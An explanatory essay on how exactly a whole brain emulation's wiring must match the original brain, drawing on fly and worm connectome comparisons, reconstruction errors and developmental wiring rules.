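# How exact must the wiring of an emulated brain be, and what does the answer mean for emulation projects?

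## What is a brain emulation, and what does "precise wiring" mean?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain, made from a scan of a real one, that reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has yet made one that counts as accurate, even for a worm. Some researchers want emulations as a test bed for neuroscience or for treatments of brain disease, and others hope to copy particular people. In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a workshop on whether emulation could work. Much of the vocabulary in later work comes from the roadmap that followed, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

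Researchers do not yet know how closely a model's wiring must match the original brain's. The answer depends on which of several things "wiring" refers to and on what the model is for.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It typically has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down the axon.

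The axon passes the signal on at synapses, tiny junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which pushes the receiving neuron towards firing (an excitatory synapse) or away from it (an inhibitory one). The synaptic weight is the strength and sign of this effect. One neuron often makes several synapses on the same partner, which together make up one connection. Some neurons also exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions.

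A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a human has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that complete synapse-level connectomes existed only for small animals such as the worm and the fly. The largest human sample mapped at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre.

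### Scan, reconstruct, run

Emulation has three steps, one of which is scanning the brain. Technicians usually preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every section under an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are 50 nanometres or less across, so the images have to resolve details of a few nanometres.

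Reconstruction turns the images into a model. Software aligns the sections, traces each neuron from one section to the next and marks the synapses. People and other software then find and correct tracing mistakes, which is called proofreading. The model then needs a type for each neuron and a strength for each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom considered estimating these parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. Recordings of activity in living animals can help fill in values that the images lack.

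A computer runs the model by calculating the state of every neuron from moment to moment. A simulated body and surroundings supply sensory input and receive the commands to the muscles.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a project could do most of this without understanding why the brain's circuits are arranged as they are. It would need a database of the parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, plus enough theory to recognise which data matter. Not needing that understanding is a large part of emulation's appeal. It also makes accuracy very important, because a builder with no theory of what a circuit does cannot tell by inspection whether a wiring error is harmless or ruinous.

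### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces a system's outputs through the same internal processes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

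Sandberg and Bostrom also state the distinction formally. A system has a state x(t), which changes with an input I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is a function of the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the system if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

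The wiring is part of f and, where learning changes the synapses, partly in x as well. Read literally, this definition therefore allows small errors in the brain's state but none in its fixed wiring, because a single wrong synapse makes F different from f. Sandberg and Bostrom worried about a related problem. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, and then two copies with very slightly different starting states drift apart, and no model can track the original for long. They suggested a softer standard: since brains work despite noise, an emulation might pass if the errors in its model and parameters stayed smaller than the brain's own noise. Its behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

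That leaves room for wiring errors, but it is not obvious how much, because a synapse missing from the model fails every time, not just occasionally like a noisy one.

Fidelity is how closely a model matches the original brain on a stated measure. Tolerance is how much error a model can contain and still meet a stated criterion of success. Researchers must state the measure or criterion before they can quantify either one.

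### The levels of detail

A builder also has to choose what the model should contain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels from John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
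| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the membrane |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the assemblies sit |
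| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Level 4 uses point neurons, which are model neurons without spatial structure. The common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Level 5 generally requires compartmental neurons, which consist of electrically coupled pieces, so that the shape of the cell affects its response. The computing power required rises steeply towards the bottom of the table.

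In an informal poll in 2007, the workshop's participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was more likely. A poll of invited experts is weak evidence, but it is still a fair picture of the disagreement, since Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary biological details as an unresolved question in 2025.

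Choosing a level of detail for an emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level the larger, slower events no longer depend on the particulars of the smaller, faster ones. Computers have this property, so one can emulate an old machine by copying what it does to its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict the large eddies without computing the small ones. If brains lack it too, then according to Sandberg and Bostrom whole brain emulation is infeasible. They cite a finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision, which raises doubt about scale separation in brains. The finding shows that small disturbances sometimes grow into differences of behaviour, but not that they usually do.

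Scale separation is easy to confuse with tolerance for wiring errors. If scale separation holds at the level of the synapse, a builder can ignore the molecules inside every synapse, but may still have to get every synapse right. Which kinds of detail an emulation can leave out is a separate question from how many mistakes it can tolerate in the detail it keeps.

### The 2025 minimum

Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum requirements for a brain emulation on the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes.

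The definition includes no number for how accurate the connectome must be. In the longer report, Zanichelli and colleagues describe an accurate connectome as "complete, including verified synaptic connections", but they give no error rate and no rule for what verification involves. They do define "whole brain" numerically, as 90% of the neurons in one edition and, on the website, as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

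A model can include a connection only if it includes both of the neurons that the connection joins. If a model lacks a random 5% of the neurons, it therefore keeps only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the connections, and at the 90% threshold it keeps 81%. These figures are only illustrative, because real omissions would not be random. Still, a model could qualify as "whole brain" with a tenth or more of the connections missing, which is in tension with the demand for a complete connectome.

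It would be unfair to call the missing number an oversight, because nobody knows what it is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative matter that must still be established after a model meets the minimum. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), lists among the critical unknowns how much models would improve with a given amount and quality of data.

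Other definitions require more. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reserves the phrase "biologically faithful" for models with a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, compartmental neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting systems of neuromodulation (chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond) and a virtual body. This definition doesn't specify an acceptable error rate for the wiring either.

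### Five things that "precise wiring" can mean

An imaginary animal has four neurons. T fires when something touches the animal, and F fires while the animal is eating. M is a motor neuron that makes the animal jump when it fires, and I is an inhibitory neuron. T makes nine synapses on M, F makes six on I, and I makes three on M. Each synapse from T or F adds one unit of input, and each synapse from I subtracts one. M fires when its total input reaches eight units, and I fires when its input reaches four.

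A touch gives M nine units, and the animal jumps. A touch during a meal gives M six units (nine minus three), and the animal keeps eating.

In the coarsest sense, precise wiring means a correct list of which neurons connect: T to M, F to I, I to M and no others. If the list omits the link from I to M, the animal leaves its food every time it is touched.

The list doesn't give the number of synapses in each connection. With seven synapses from T to M instead of nine, the animal never jumps. With eleven, it jumps even during meals. Anything from eight to ten works, so the circuit tolerates an error of one synapse in either direction. It also tolerates the loss of one of I's three synapses. But if T has ten synapses and I has only two, a touch during a meal brings M to exactly eight, and the animal jumps. Two errors that are harmless alone can therefore cause a failure together, so a tolerance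 measured for one connection at a time may be too generous for the whole circuit.

The model also needs the sign and strength of each synapse's effect. If it treats I as excitatory, eating no longer holds back the jump. If each of T's synapses really delivers 0.8 of a unit, nine of them add up to 7.2, and the animal sits still. The connectome is identical in every case. Electron microscope images give some help with sign, because in the cortex inhibitory synapses tend to look symmetrical and excitatory ones asymmetrical, with exceptions. They help less with strength. Sandberg and Bostrom note that many synapses are "silent", with little or no effect until something activates them, and look the same as working ones.

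The position of a synapse on the cell can also matter. Suppose I's synapses sit on the branch that carries T's signal to M's cell body, where they can intercept the current. On a distant branch, the same three synapses might subtract only one unit, and the animal would jump at meals again. A point neuron has no branches, so a project that uses point neurons doesn't need to know where on the cell each synapse sits. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought interactions among a neuron's branches might do too much of the brain's computing for a point neuron to capture.

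Finally, the model needs the right cell types. M's threshold of eight was a property of the cell, not of any synapse. If the model classed M as a type of cell with a threshold of ten, the emulated animal would never jump, even if the map were perfect. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, there may be as many as 10,000 types of neuron, and cells of different types do not always differ in shape.

A connectome from electron microscopy mainly records which neurons connect, how many synapses they share, and where those synapses are. A project that promises a precise connectome is therefore usually not promising precise synaptic strengths, and its cell types may be inferred.

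### How a wiring map goes wrong

*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020), which maps much of a fruit fly's brain, sorts the mistakes of its tracing software into two classes. A split error, or false split, breaks one neuron into several pieces. A merge error, or false merge, joins two neurons into one. A map can also have errors in its synapses. A missed synapse is a real one that the map lacks, and a false synapse is one that the map contains but the brain does not.

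A single split or merge can misplace many synapses at once. If the software breaks T's axon so that four of its nine synapses end up on a disconnected fragment, M receives five units and the animal never jumps. If it merges T with F, every touch also excites I, M receives six units, and the animal still never jumps. The numbers are larger in real tissue. An annotator who rechecked the proofread neurons in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) found that three remaining splits in the dendrites had cut off 160 synapses and three merges had added 117 that belonged elsewhere.

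A split also destroys routes through the cell. *Neural Reconstruction Integrity* (2018) proposes a score for maps that accounts for this. If a neuron is split into pieces A and B, the score counts every pairing of a synapse on A with a synapse on B as lost, even if both synapses are still on the map.

The percentage of wrong synapses alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The invented animal has eighteen synapses, so losing four is an error rate of 22%. If all four are lost because T's axon is split, the animal cannot jump. If the losses are scattered, with one from T, two from F and one from I, it behaves exactly as before, since a touch still gives M eight units and a touch during a meal gives M six.

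### Three criteria of success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank what an emulation project could achieve, from a list of the brain's parts to an emulation that continues a person's identity. They set aside the highest levels, which involve consciousness and personal identity, because they consider these too poorly understood. Three criteria from the middle of the ranking matter most for wiring.

The least specific goal is a working brain of the species, which they call a species-generic emulation. It shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species and can learn as its members do, but it need not resemble any particular individual. In the invented animal, eight, nine or ten synapses from T to M all meet this criterion as far as jumping is concerned. But the emulation also needs the right rules for changing synapses in order to learn, and no static map contains those rules.

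A stricter aim is to make the emulation behave like a particular individual. Suppose a light touch has only 0.8 of the usual effect. An animal with ten synapses from T to M then receives eight units and jumps, while an animal with nine receives 7.2 and does not. To copy the first animal, the builder has to reproduce all ten synapses exactly, whereas eight would have met the species criterion. Sandberg and Bostrom count this kind of emulation as successful if its activity is more like that of the original brain than that of any other brain. The permitted error therefore depends on how much brains within the species differ. If they differ a lot, a fairly inaccurate copy may still be closer to its original than to any other brain.

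Sandberg and Bostrom include keeping most of the individual's memories and skills in the same criterion. This works better as a third criterion, because a copy could have the original's temperament but none of its memories or skills. Suppose the jumpy animal has one more neuron, which responds to an odour and makes four synapses on M. The odour alone supplies four units, which is too few to make the animal jump. If the animal then learns that the odour comes before a blow, and this learning doubles the strength of those four synapses, the odour supplies eight units and the animal jumps before the blow arrives. A copy with every connection and synapse count correct, but with standard synapse strengths, would be just as jumpy at a light touch but would not jump at the odour.

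## How much does wiring differ between healthy brains of one species?

If two healthy animals of the same species differ in a connection and both behave normally, then normal behaviour does not depend on the exact form of that connection. The definitions of emulation include no numerical limit on errors, but researchers could use this argument from natural variation to set one by measuring how much healthy brains differ. A model with errors no larger than that should still work as a brain of its species.

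Evolution also gives us reason to expect some imprecision in the wiring of healthy brains. The Luo Lab at Stanford argues in *Wiring specificity of neural circuits, how precise needs it to be?* that wiring more precise than a circuit needs adds little to its function and makes it harder for each neuron to find the right partners.

### Three hemispheres from two flies

The best measurements come from the fruit fly. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues compared maps of two adult female brains in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024). FlyWire covers one whole brain, and the hemibrain, introduced in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020), covers about half of the other. The two halves of a fly's brain are nearly mirror images, so the researchers could compare three hemispheres.

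Before checking whether a connection recurs, the researchers had to match neurons between the two brains. They warped the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates and used software to score how closely each one resembled about 84,000 FlyWire neurons in shape. People then reviewed the candidates and kept only the confident matches. Where several neurons looked alike, the researchers also compared their synaptic partners. From a hand-checked sample, they estimated that 99% of the hemibrain's neurons have a very similar-looking counterpart in FlyWire.

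The hemibrain project had proposed 5,235 neuron types based on shape, but Schlegel and colleagues could not find 32% of them in FlyWire. They suspect that most of the missing types reflect peculiarities of one brain. They therefore adopted a stricter definition, under which neurons form a type only if each is more similar to its counterparts in a second brain than to any other neuron in its own. With this definition, they confidently matched 3,643 types across the two brains.

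These types account for only about half of the synapses in FlyWire's central brain, and the unmatched neurons may well be more variable. The method is also somewhat circular, since the researchers used connections to settle difficult matches and then measured how well the connections agreed. Both problems would make fly brains look more alike than they are.

### Strong connections recur and weak ones often do not

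In this comparison, a "connection" means all the synapses from one cell type to another within a hemisphere. For the 59% of matched types that have a single neuron per hemisphere, this is close to the ordinary meaning, a link between two individual neurons. For types with more neurons, the total can recur even if the individual neurons have different partners.

Only 53% of the hemibrain's connections also appeared in FlyWire, but those that did not were mostly weak. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and a 16% chance of appearing in both. A connection with more than ten synapses in any hemisphere had a better than 90% chance of appearing in the other hemispheres. Only 16% of connections are that strong, but they contain about 79% of all synapses.

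Schlegel and colleagues give a second threshold, based on the share of the receiving type's input that a connection supplies. At 0.9% or more, a connection also has a better than 90% chance of recurring. (The Luo Lab quotes 1%, the figure in an earlier version of the paper.) About 7% of connections meet the 0.9% threshold, and they contain 54% of the synapses. For a 99% chance of recurring, the two thresholds rise to 31 synapses or 2.6% of the input.

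The fly's larva shows the same pattern. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023), which maps the larval brain's roughly 3,000 neurons, reports that over 80% of connections with at least five synapses appear on both sides of the brain, as do over 95% of those with at least ten. *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry exhibited by a whole insect brain connectome* finds a statistically significant difference between the larva's hemispheres when it compares every connection, but not when it compares only the strongest ones, especially if strength is measured as a share of the receiving neuron's input.

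A connection's share of its target's input may be a more meaningful measure than its synapse count. *Generative network modeling* cites a comparison of younger and older larvae in which the number of synapses from one cell type onto its targets increased three- to tenfold with age, while their share of each target's input stayed roughly constant. If neurons respond to proportions, a map that misses a fifth of the synapses evenly across the brain may do less harm than one that misses the same fraction unevenly.

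Even strong connections sometimes differ. In FlyWire's right hemisphere, the neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from the neuron PLP146, but it receives none from PLP146 in the left hemisphere or in the hemibrain. Schlegel and colleagues think the difference may well be an accident of development.

### Two sides of one brain, and two brains

Even when a connection recurs, its strength can vary a lot. The table gives Schlegel and colleagues' comparisons of the two sides of the FlyWire brain, and of the hemibrain with FlyWire. The last three rows describe connections that have 30 synapses in the first hemisphere and are also present in the second.

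| Measure | Two sides of one brain | Two brains |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that recur | 59–61% | 53% |
| Cell types that differ in number of neurons | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 |
| Correlation of synapse counts | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Average count in the second hemisphere | 31 | 29 |
| Weakest quarter | 21 or fewer | fewer than 13 |
| Weakest twentieth | 1–8 | 1–2 |

The averages hardly move, but the spread is large. Between two flies, a quarter of these connections lose more than half their synapses.

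In every table row about spread or recurrence, the two sides of one brain are more alike than two brains are. The Luo Lab asks whether this comes only from differences between the animals, or whether the left and right sides coordinate their wiring as they develop. Part of the difference is technical, because the two projects used different kinds of electron microscopy and attached different fractions of the synapses to neurons, and the edge of the hemibrain cuts some neurons off. When Schlegel and colleagues measured connections by share of input instead of by count, the chance of recurrence was almost the same within one brain as between two.

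Comparisons between animals are still better evidence for the argument from natural variation than comparisons between the two sides of one brain. The two sides share genes and upbringing, so they are not independent samples of healthy fly wiring. Schlegel and colleagues saw signs that a brain's peculiarities can appear on both sides, and they recommend using at least three hemispheres to define cell types.

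### How much of the variation is real?

A connection can also differ between two maps because one of the maps is wrong. Schlegel and colleagues estimated how much of the variation such errors could explain. They created an imaginary "true" connectome by scaling up each connection in FlyWire to allow for synapses that the project had not attached to any proofread neuron. Then they randomly dropped synapses at the rate at which the real map lacks them, and added and deleted others at the detection software's known error rates. They repeated this many times to get the range of synapse counts that error alone would produce.

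On average, 65% of the observed variability between FlyWire's hemispheres fell within the range that error could produce. For the weakest connections, the figure approached 100%. One connection had 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, a difference well within that range. The researchers suggest giving little weight to differences of 30% or less.

A difference within the range may be real, but the data cannot rule out error. The model covers only two sources of error, unattached synapses and mistakes in detecting synapses, so false merges could account for some of the remaining 35%.

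Weak connections vary the most between maps, but the maps cannot show how much of that variation is real. This weakens the argument from natural variation where it seemed to allow the most error. If the software missed a one-synapse connection in one map, then both flies have the connection, and the difference between the maps is no evidence that a fly can do without it. The larval data have the same limitation. According to *The connectome of an insect brain*, nobody can tell whether weak connections are irregular because of reconstruction error or because of chance events in development.

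### Male and female flies

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published by Berg, Beckett and colleagues in September 2026, maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord and compares the map with the female maps. Its abstract lists 8,069 cell types with the same form in both sexes, 138 that differ between the sexes, 289 that only the male has and 71 that only the female has. About 12% of the neurons in the male brain and 4% in the female brain differ in wiring, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the work.

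These percentages may still change. They were 18% and 8% in a preprint from the previous October, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025).

The preprint also shows how hard it is to compare two maps. The researchers first discarded connections with fewer than eight synapses in the male or eleven in the female, which left 721,000 of the 3.74 million connections to compare. For each remaining connection, they divided the difference between the sexes by the variation between left and right within each sex. They counted a difference as a sex difference if it was large and appeared on both sides.

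Even so, the test flagged 11% of the connections between cell types that look the same in males and females. Berg and colleagues reviewed the 500 types that came up most often and changed their verdict on fewer than five. Tracing problems and inconsistent definitions of cell types explained most of the apparent differences, so they left this group out of their count and called the result a lower bound. Checking that the left and right sides agreed had not been enough to filter out technical errors, because these often affect both sides of a map.

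Some differences were real and unrelated to sex. The female brain has one neuron of a particular visual type on each side, but the male has it on only one side, which suggests a developmental error. Berg and colleagues estimate that such errors affect fewer than 1% of the neurons in each hemisphere. A fly can evidently survive to adulthood with a neuron missing, though nobody knows how the loss affected this one.

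The sex differences show a limit of the argument from natural variation. Neurons called vpoENs respond to courtship song and have the same shape in both sexes. In females they connect strongly to neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating. Males lack those neurons, and their vpoENs connect strongly to a type of P1 neuron, part of a group that promotes courtship song and aggression. Both arrangements are healthy, but a model of a female with the male's connections would fail at something that female flies normally do.

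So it isn't enough for two healthy animals to differ in a connection; they must also behave alike in whatever that connection affects. With males and females, an observer knows which behaviours to check, but two females may differ in behaviours that nobody recorded before their brains were imaged. Berg and colleagues chose their male from 44 candidates for the quality of its preserved tissue, not for its behaviour.

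### Genetically identical worms

Comparisons between flies don't show how much of the variation is genetic. The worm *C. elegans* allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can raise genetically identical animals. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the connectomes of eight such worms at different ages from hatching to adulthood, according to *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes across Development*.

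Since the eight worms share their genes, any difference between them must come from age, experience, chance or reconstruction error. Age is the easiest to separate out. A connection that all the older worms have and all the younger ones lack is probably part of normal growth, but one that varies between worms regardless of age needs another explanation. Worms do have such variable connections, and *The connectome of an insect brain* compares them to the weak, variable connections of the fly larva.

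By contrast, later connectomes and molecular data clearly support the 118 cell types that researchers inferred from the worm's first connectome, according to Schlegel and colleagues. Worms with identical genes therefore have the same types of cells, but not exactly the same connections between them.

No single series of electron microscope images covers a whole worm, so the whole-animal diagrams combine data from several animals and fill the remaining gaps by extrapolation. Because wiring varies between worms, an emulation based on such a diagram may have wiring that no real worm ever had.

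### Mammals

Nobody has a synapse-level connectome of a whole mammalian brain, so researchers cannot yet compare two. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain has roughly 100 million neurons and call it "a desirable but currently intractable target". They note that regions below the cortex are generally assumed to be more stereotyped than the cortex, with the same connections recurring more reliably from one individual to the next. The cortex also has some recurring circuit patterns, and there is recent evidence that genes fix some of its elements.

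It isn't even clear what researchers would count when comparing two mammal brains. In the fly, they can often find a neuron's counterpart in another brain. For mammals, they have validated catalogues of around 100 cell types in a few places, such as the retina and the motor cortex. Molecular atlases of the mouse contain up to 5,000 clusters of cells, but researchers don't yet know which are the finest groups that recur in every individual. Without a way to match individual neurons between two mouse brains, they would have to compare how often cells of one type connect to cells of another. Two brains could agree perfectly on that measure and share hardly any individual connections. Applying the fly's ten-synapse threshold to a mouse or a human would therefore be a guess.

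### Variation that compensates for other variation

The argument from natural variation also has a gap. Natural variation shows that each observed form of a connection works in some healthy brain, but a builder who wants to tolerate errors needs to know that each form would work in the particular brain that the model copies.

The invented animal from the previous section shows the difference. Its touch neuron T excites the motor neuron M, its inhibitory neuron I holds M back during meals, and M fires when it receives at least eight units. Suppose one healthy animal has twelve synapses from T to M and five from I to M. A touch gives M twelve units, and the animal jumps. During a meal, a touch gives M seven units, and the animal keeps eating. A second animal has eight synapses from T to M and one from I to M. A touch gives its M eight units, or seven during a meal, so it behaves like the first.

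Suppose a model combines the first animal's twelve synapses from T with the second animal's single synapse from I. A touch during a meal then gives M eleven units, and the modeled animal leaves its food, even though both counts came from healthy animals. A builder who knew only that T's count ranges from eight to twelve and I's from one to five could choose among 25 combinations, ten of which would fail in this way.

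Schlegel and colleagues found what looks like a real difference between flies in the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about odours. Its main neurons, the Kenyon cells, number about 2,600 in each FlyWire hemisphere and 1,917 in the hemibrain. One type, KCg-m, is almost twice as common in FlyWire. Each KCg-m cell there takes input from fewer kinds of odour-carrying neuron, about 5.8 on average compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain, through individual connections of about the same strength. Each also receives proportionally less inhibition. As a result, the two flies have a similar balance of excitation and inhibition, and their KCg-m cells provide similar total input to the mushroom body's output neurons.

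A model with FlyWire's cells and inhibition but the hemibrain's number of odour inputs per cell would give each KCg-m neuron about 50% more excitation, with no extra inhibition to balance it. Nobody has tested what that would do to a fly's sense of smell. Two flies are also weak evidence for a rule of compensation, and earlier experiments suggest the opposite. When researchers genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells, the cells seemed to gain inputs rather than lose them. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the timing and nature of the change, and the cell types affected, may explain the discrepancy. If so, a builder could not use one rule to correct for every mismatch.

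Reconstruction errors are more dangerous than natural differences of the same size. A fly that grows extra Kenyon cells can adjust the rest of its circuit, but when software drops a fifth of a neuron's inputs, nothing else in the map changes to compensate. Natural variation is therefore much better evidence that one healthy fly's complete wiring could replace another's than that an emulation would work with a mix of the two or with random errors of the same size.

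It also doesn't support leaving out the weak connections. About 84% of the connections that Schlegel and colleagues compared fall below their ten-synapse threshold, and together these contain about a fifth of the synapses. Flies differ in which weak connections they have, but every fly in the comparison has a great many. A fly may be able to do without any particular one and still need most of them. Schlegel and colleagues warn that connections below their thresholds may contribute significantly to the brain's function. *The connectome of an insect brain* suggests that they might, for example, hold a neuron's voltage at a certain level or add useful noise.

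*The connectome of an insect brain* also lists the possibility that weak connections help make one animal behave differently from another. If so, a model with the wrong weak connections could behave like a normal fly but not like the particular fly that was scanned. A project that aims to copy an individual would then have to reproduce the ways its wiring differs from that of other flies, including weak connections that current maps cannot reliably distinguish from errors.

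## Where does development fix the wiring exactly, and where does it leave it loose?

Strong connections recur from one healthy fly to the next, so something that all flies share must produce them. Genes are the obvious candidate. The more of a brain's wiring genes fix, the more a builder could take from a general template of the species, and the less a scan would have to supply.

### The genome's information budget

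Each base pair of DNA can take one of four forms, so it carries at most two bits. The human genome has about three billion base pairs and can therefore hold at most about six billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared this capacity with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing just the target of each synapse in a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. With 170 trillion synapses, the ratio is about a million.

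The wiring of small animals comes much closer to fitting in the genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put the capacity of the *C. elegans* genome at about 2 × 10⁸ bits in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A table with one entry for every pair of the worm's 302 neurons takes about 9 × 10⁴ bits, or a few times that with synaptic strengths, so the genome has ample room. The fruit fly is a borderline case. Naming one of its 140,000 neurons takes about 17 bits, so a list for 50 million synapses takes 850 million bits, roughly three times what the fly's genome of about 140 million base pairs can hold.

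A genome too small to list every connection in the brain must contain rules for wiring instead, as Zador concludes. A genome with room for such a list may not contain one, and even worms with identical genes differ in some connections.

A genome too small to list every connection in the brain could still specify the wiring exactly. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is very short, yet it fixes every connection in a grid of any size. Whatever the genome leaves unspecified need not come from experience, either. If every neuron picked ten partners at random, the wiring would take an enormous list to write down, although the brain had learned nothing. Listing every connection also overstates how much information is needed to specify the brain's wiring. According to *Constructive connectomics*, a naive encoding of the mouse connectome would take about 10 terabytes, but such an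 encoding allows for far too many possible wirings.

The size of the genome limits what a species template can contain. Any wiring that people share because of their genes, rather than similar experiences, must be derivable from less than a gigabyte of genetic information plus the machinery of the cell. Nobody can yet derive it, so in practice a template would have to come from scans of several brains.

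### Can a short set of rules produce a working network?

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks. They took a network with about 600,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, and used a much smaller network in place of a genome. The small network took two binary labels, one for each of two neurons in the large network, and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to predict the resulting weights, replaced the weights with the predictions, and repeated the cycle.

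A small network with about 2,000 parameters generated a large network, with 322 times as many parameters, that recognised 94% of digits before any further training. A fully trained network recognised about 98%, and guessing would give 10%. When the large network had 1,038 times as many parameters as the small one, accuracy was still 79%. Shuffling the generated weights among the connections reduced accuracy to chance, although the shuffled network then learned unusually fast.

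The generated weights only approximated the trained ones, but they worked because the procedure favoured approximations that did the task well. A builder who used a rule to fill in missing wiring could get a similar result only if the rule captured the features that matter to the circuit's function. Matching the overall distribution of synaptic strengths would not be enough. The experiment also differs greatly from the case of a human brain, because the brain's wiring would have to be compressed hundreds of times more and the tasks were simple kinds of image recognition.

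### Circuits that need particular cells, or even particular branches

Some circuits fail unless each cell connects to the right individual partners. To detect the direction of motion, a circuit has to compare signals from neighbouring points in the visual field at slightly different times. In the fly, neurons called T4 cells do this for moving bright edges. Each of the four T4 subtypes detects a different direction, and each T4 cell receives different kinds of input at the tip, middle and base of its dendrite. Even if the inputs were of the right kinds, the comparison would be spoiled if they came from the wrong neighbouring points.

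The circuits that supply T4 cells repeat in hundreds of columns, one for each point in the visual field. Takemura and colleagues (2015) reconstructed seven neighbouring columns and found that fewer than 1% of synaptic contacts fell outside the circuit common to all seven, though the number of synapses in each connection varied. Wiring this precise need not require much of the genome, because the same instructions can serve for every column.

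In one circuit of the mammalian retina, the wiring is specific down to the individual branch. The branches of a starburst amacrine cell spread out in all directions, and each responds best to motion from the cell body towards its tip. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) recorded the responses of direction-selective cells in a mouse retina and then reconstructed the same tissue with an electron microscope. Each starburst branch mostly inhibited cells that preferred motion opposite to the direction in which the branch pointed, so different branches of one starburst cell need different partners. To reproduce this, a model built from point neurons would have to represent each starburst cell as several neurons.

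### Circuits that only need the right type of cell

The fly's sense of smell needs less precision. According to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, each olfactory receptor neuron in the antennae uses one or two of 75 receptor genes. The axons of neurons with the same receptor meet in one of 54 clusters of synapses called glomeruli. The signals are carried onward by about 150 projection neurons, each with dendrites in a single glomerulus.

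An axon that grew into the wrong glomerulus would signal the wrong smell, but within the right glomerulus it makes little difference which receptor neuron connects to which projection neuron. The Luo Lab cites this circuit and the connections from motor neurons to muscles as examples of wiring that is specific between cell types but doesn't need to be specific between individual cells. A builder could swap two receptor neurons of the same type without harm, even though a comparison of individual connections would count every swapped synapse as an error.

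### Circuits that draw their inputs at random

Projection neurons send signals to the lateral horn and the mushroom body. The wiring in the lateral horn is much the same in every fly, and researchers think it underlies innate responses to smells. In the mushroom body, each of about 2,000 Kenyon cells takes input from up to about ten projection neurons. Caron and colleagues (2013) traced the inputs of about 200 Kenyon cells and found no pattern in which glomeruli supplied the same cell. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues, 2020) describes this wiring as highly random and different in each fly. More complete maps have since revealed some order. *Drosophila olfaction* reports that projection neurons for food-related smells converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict.

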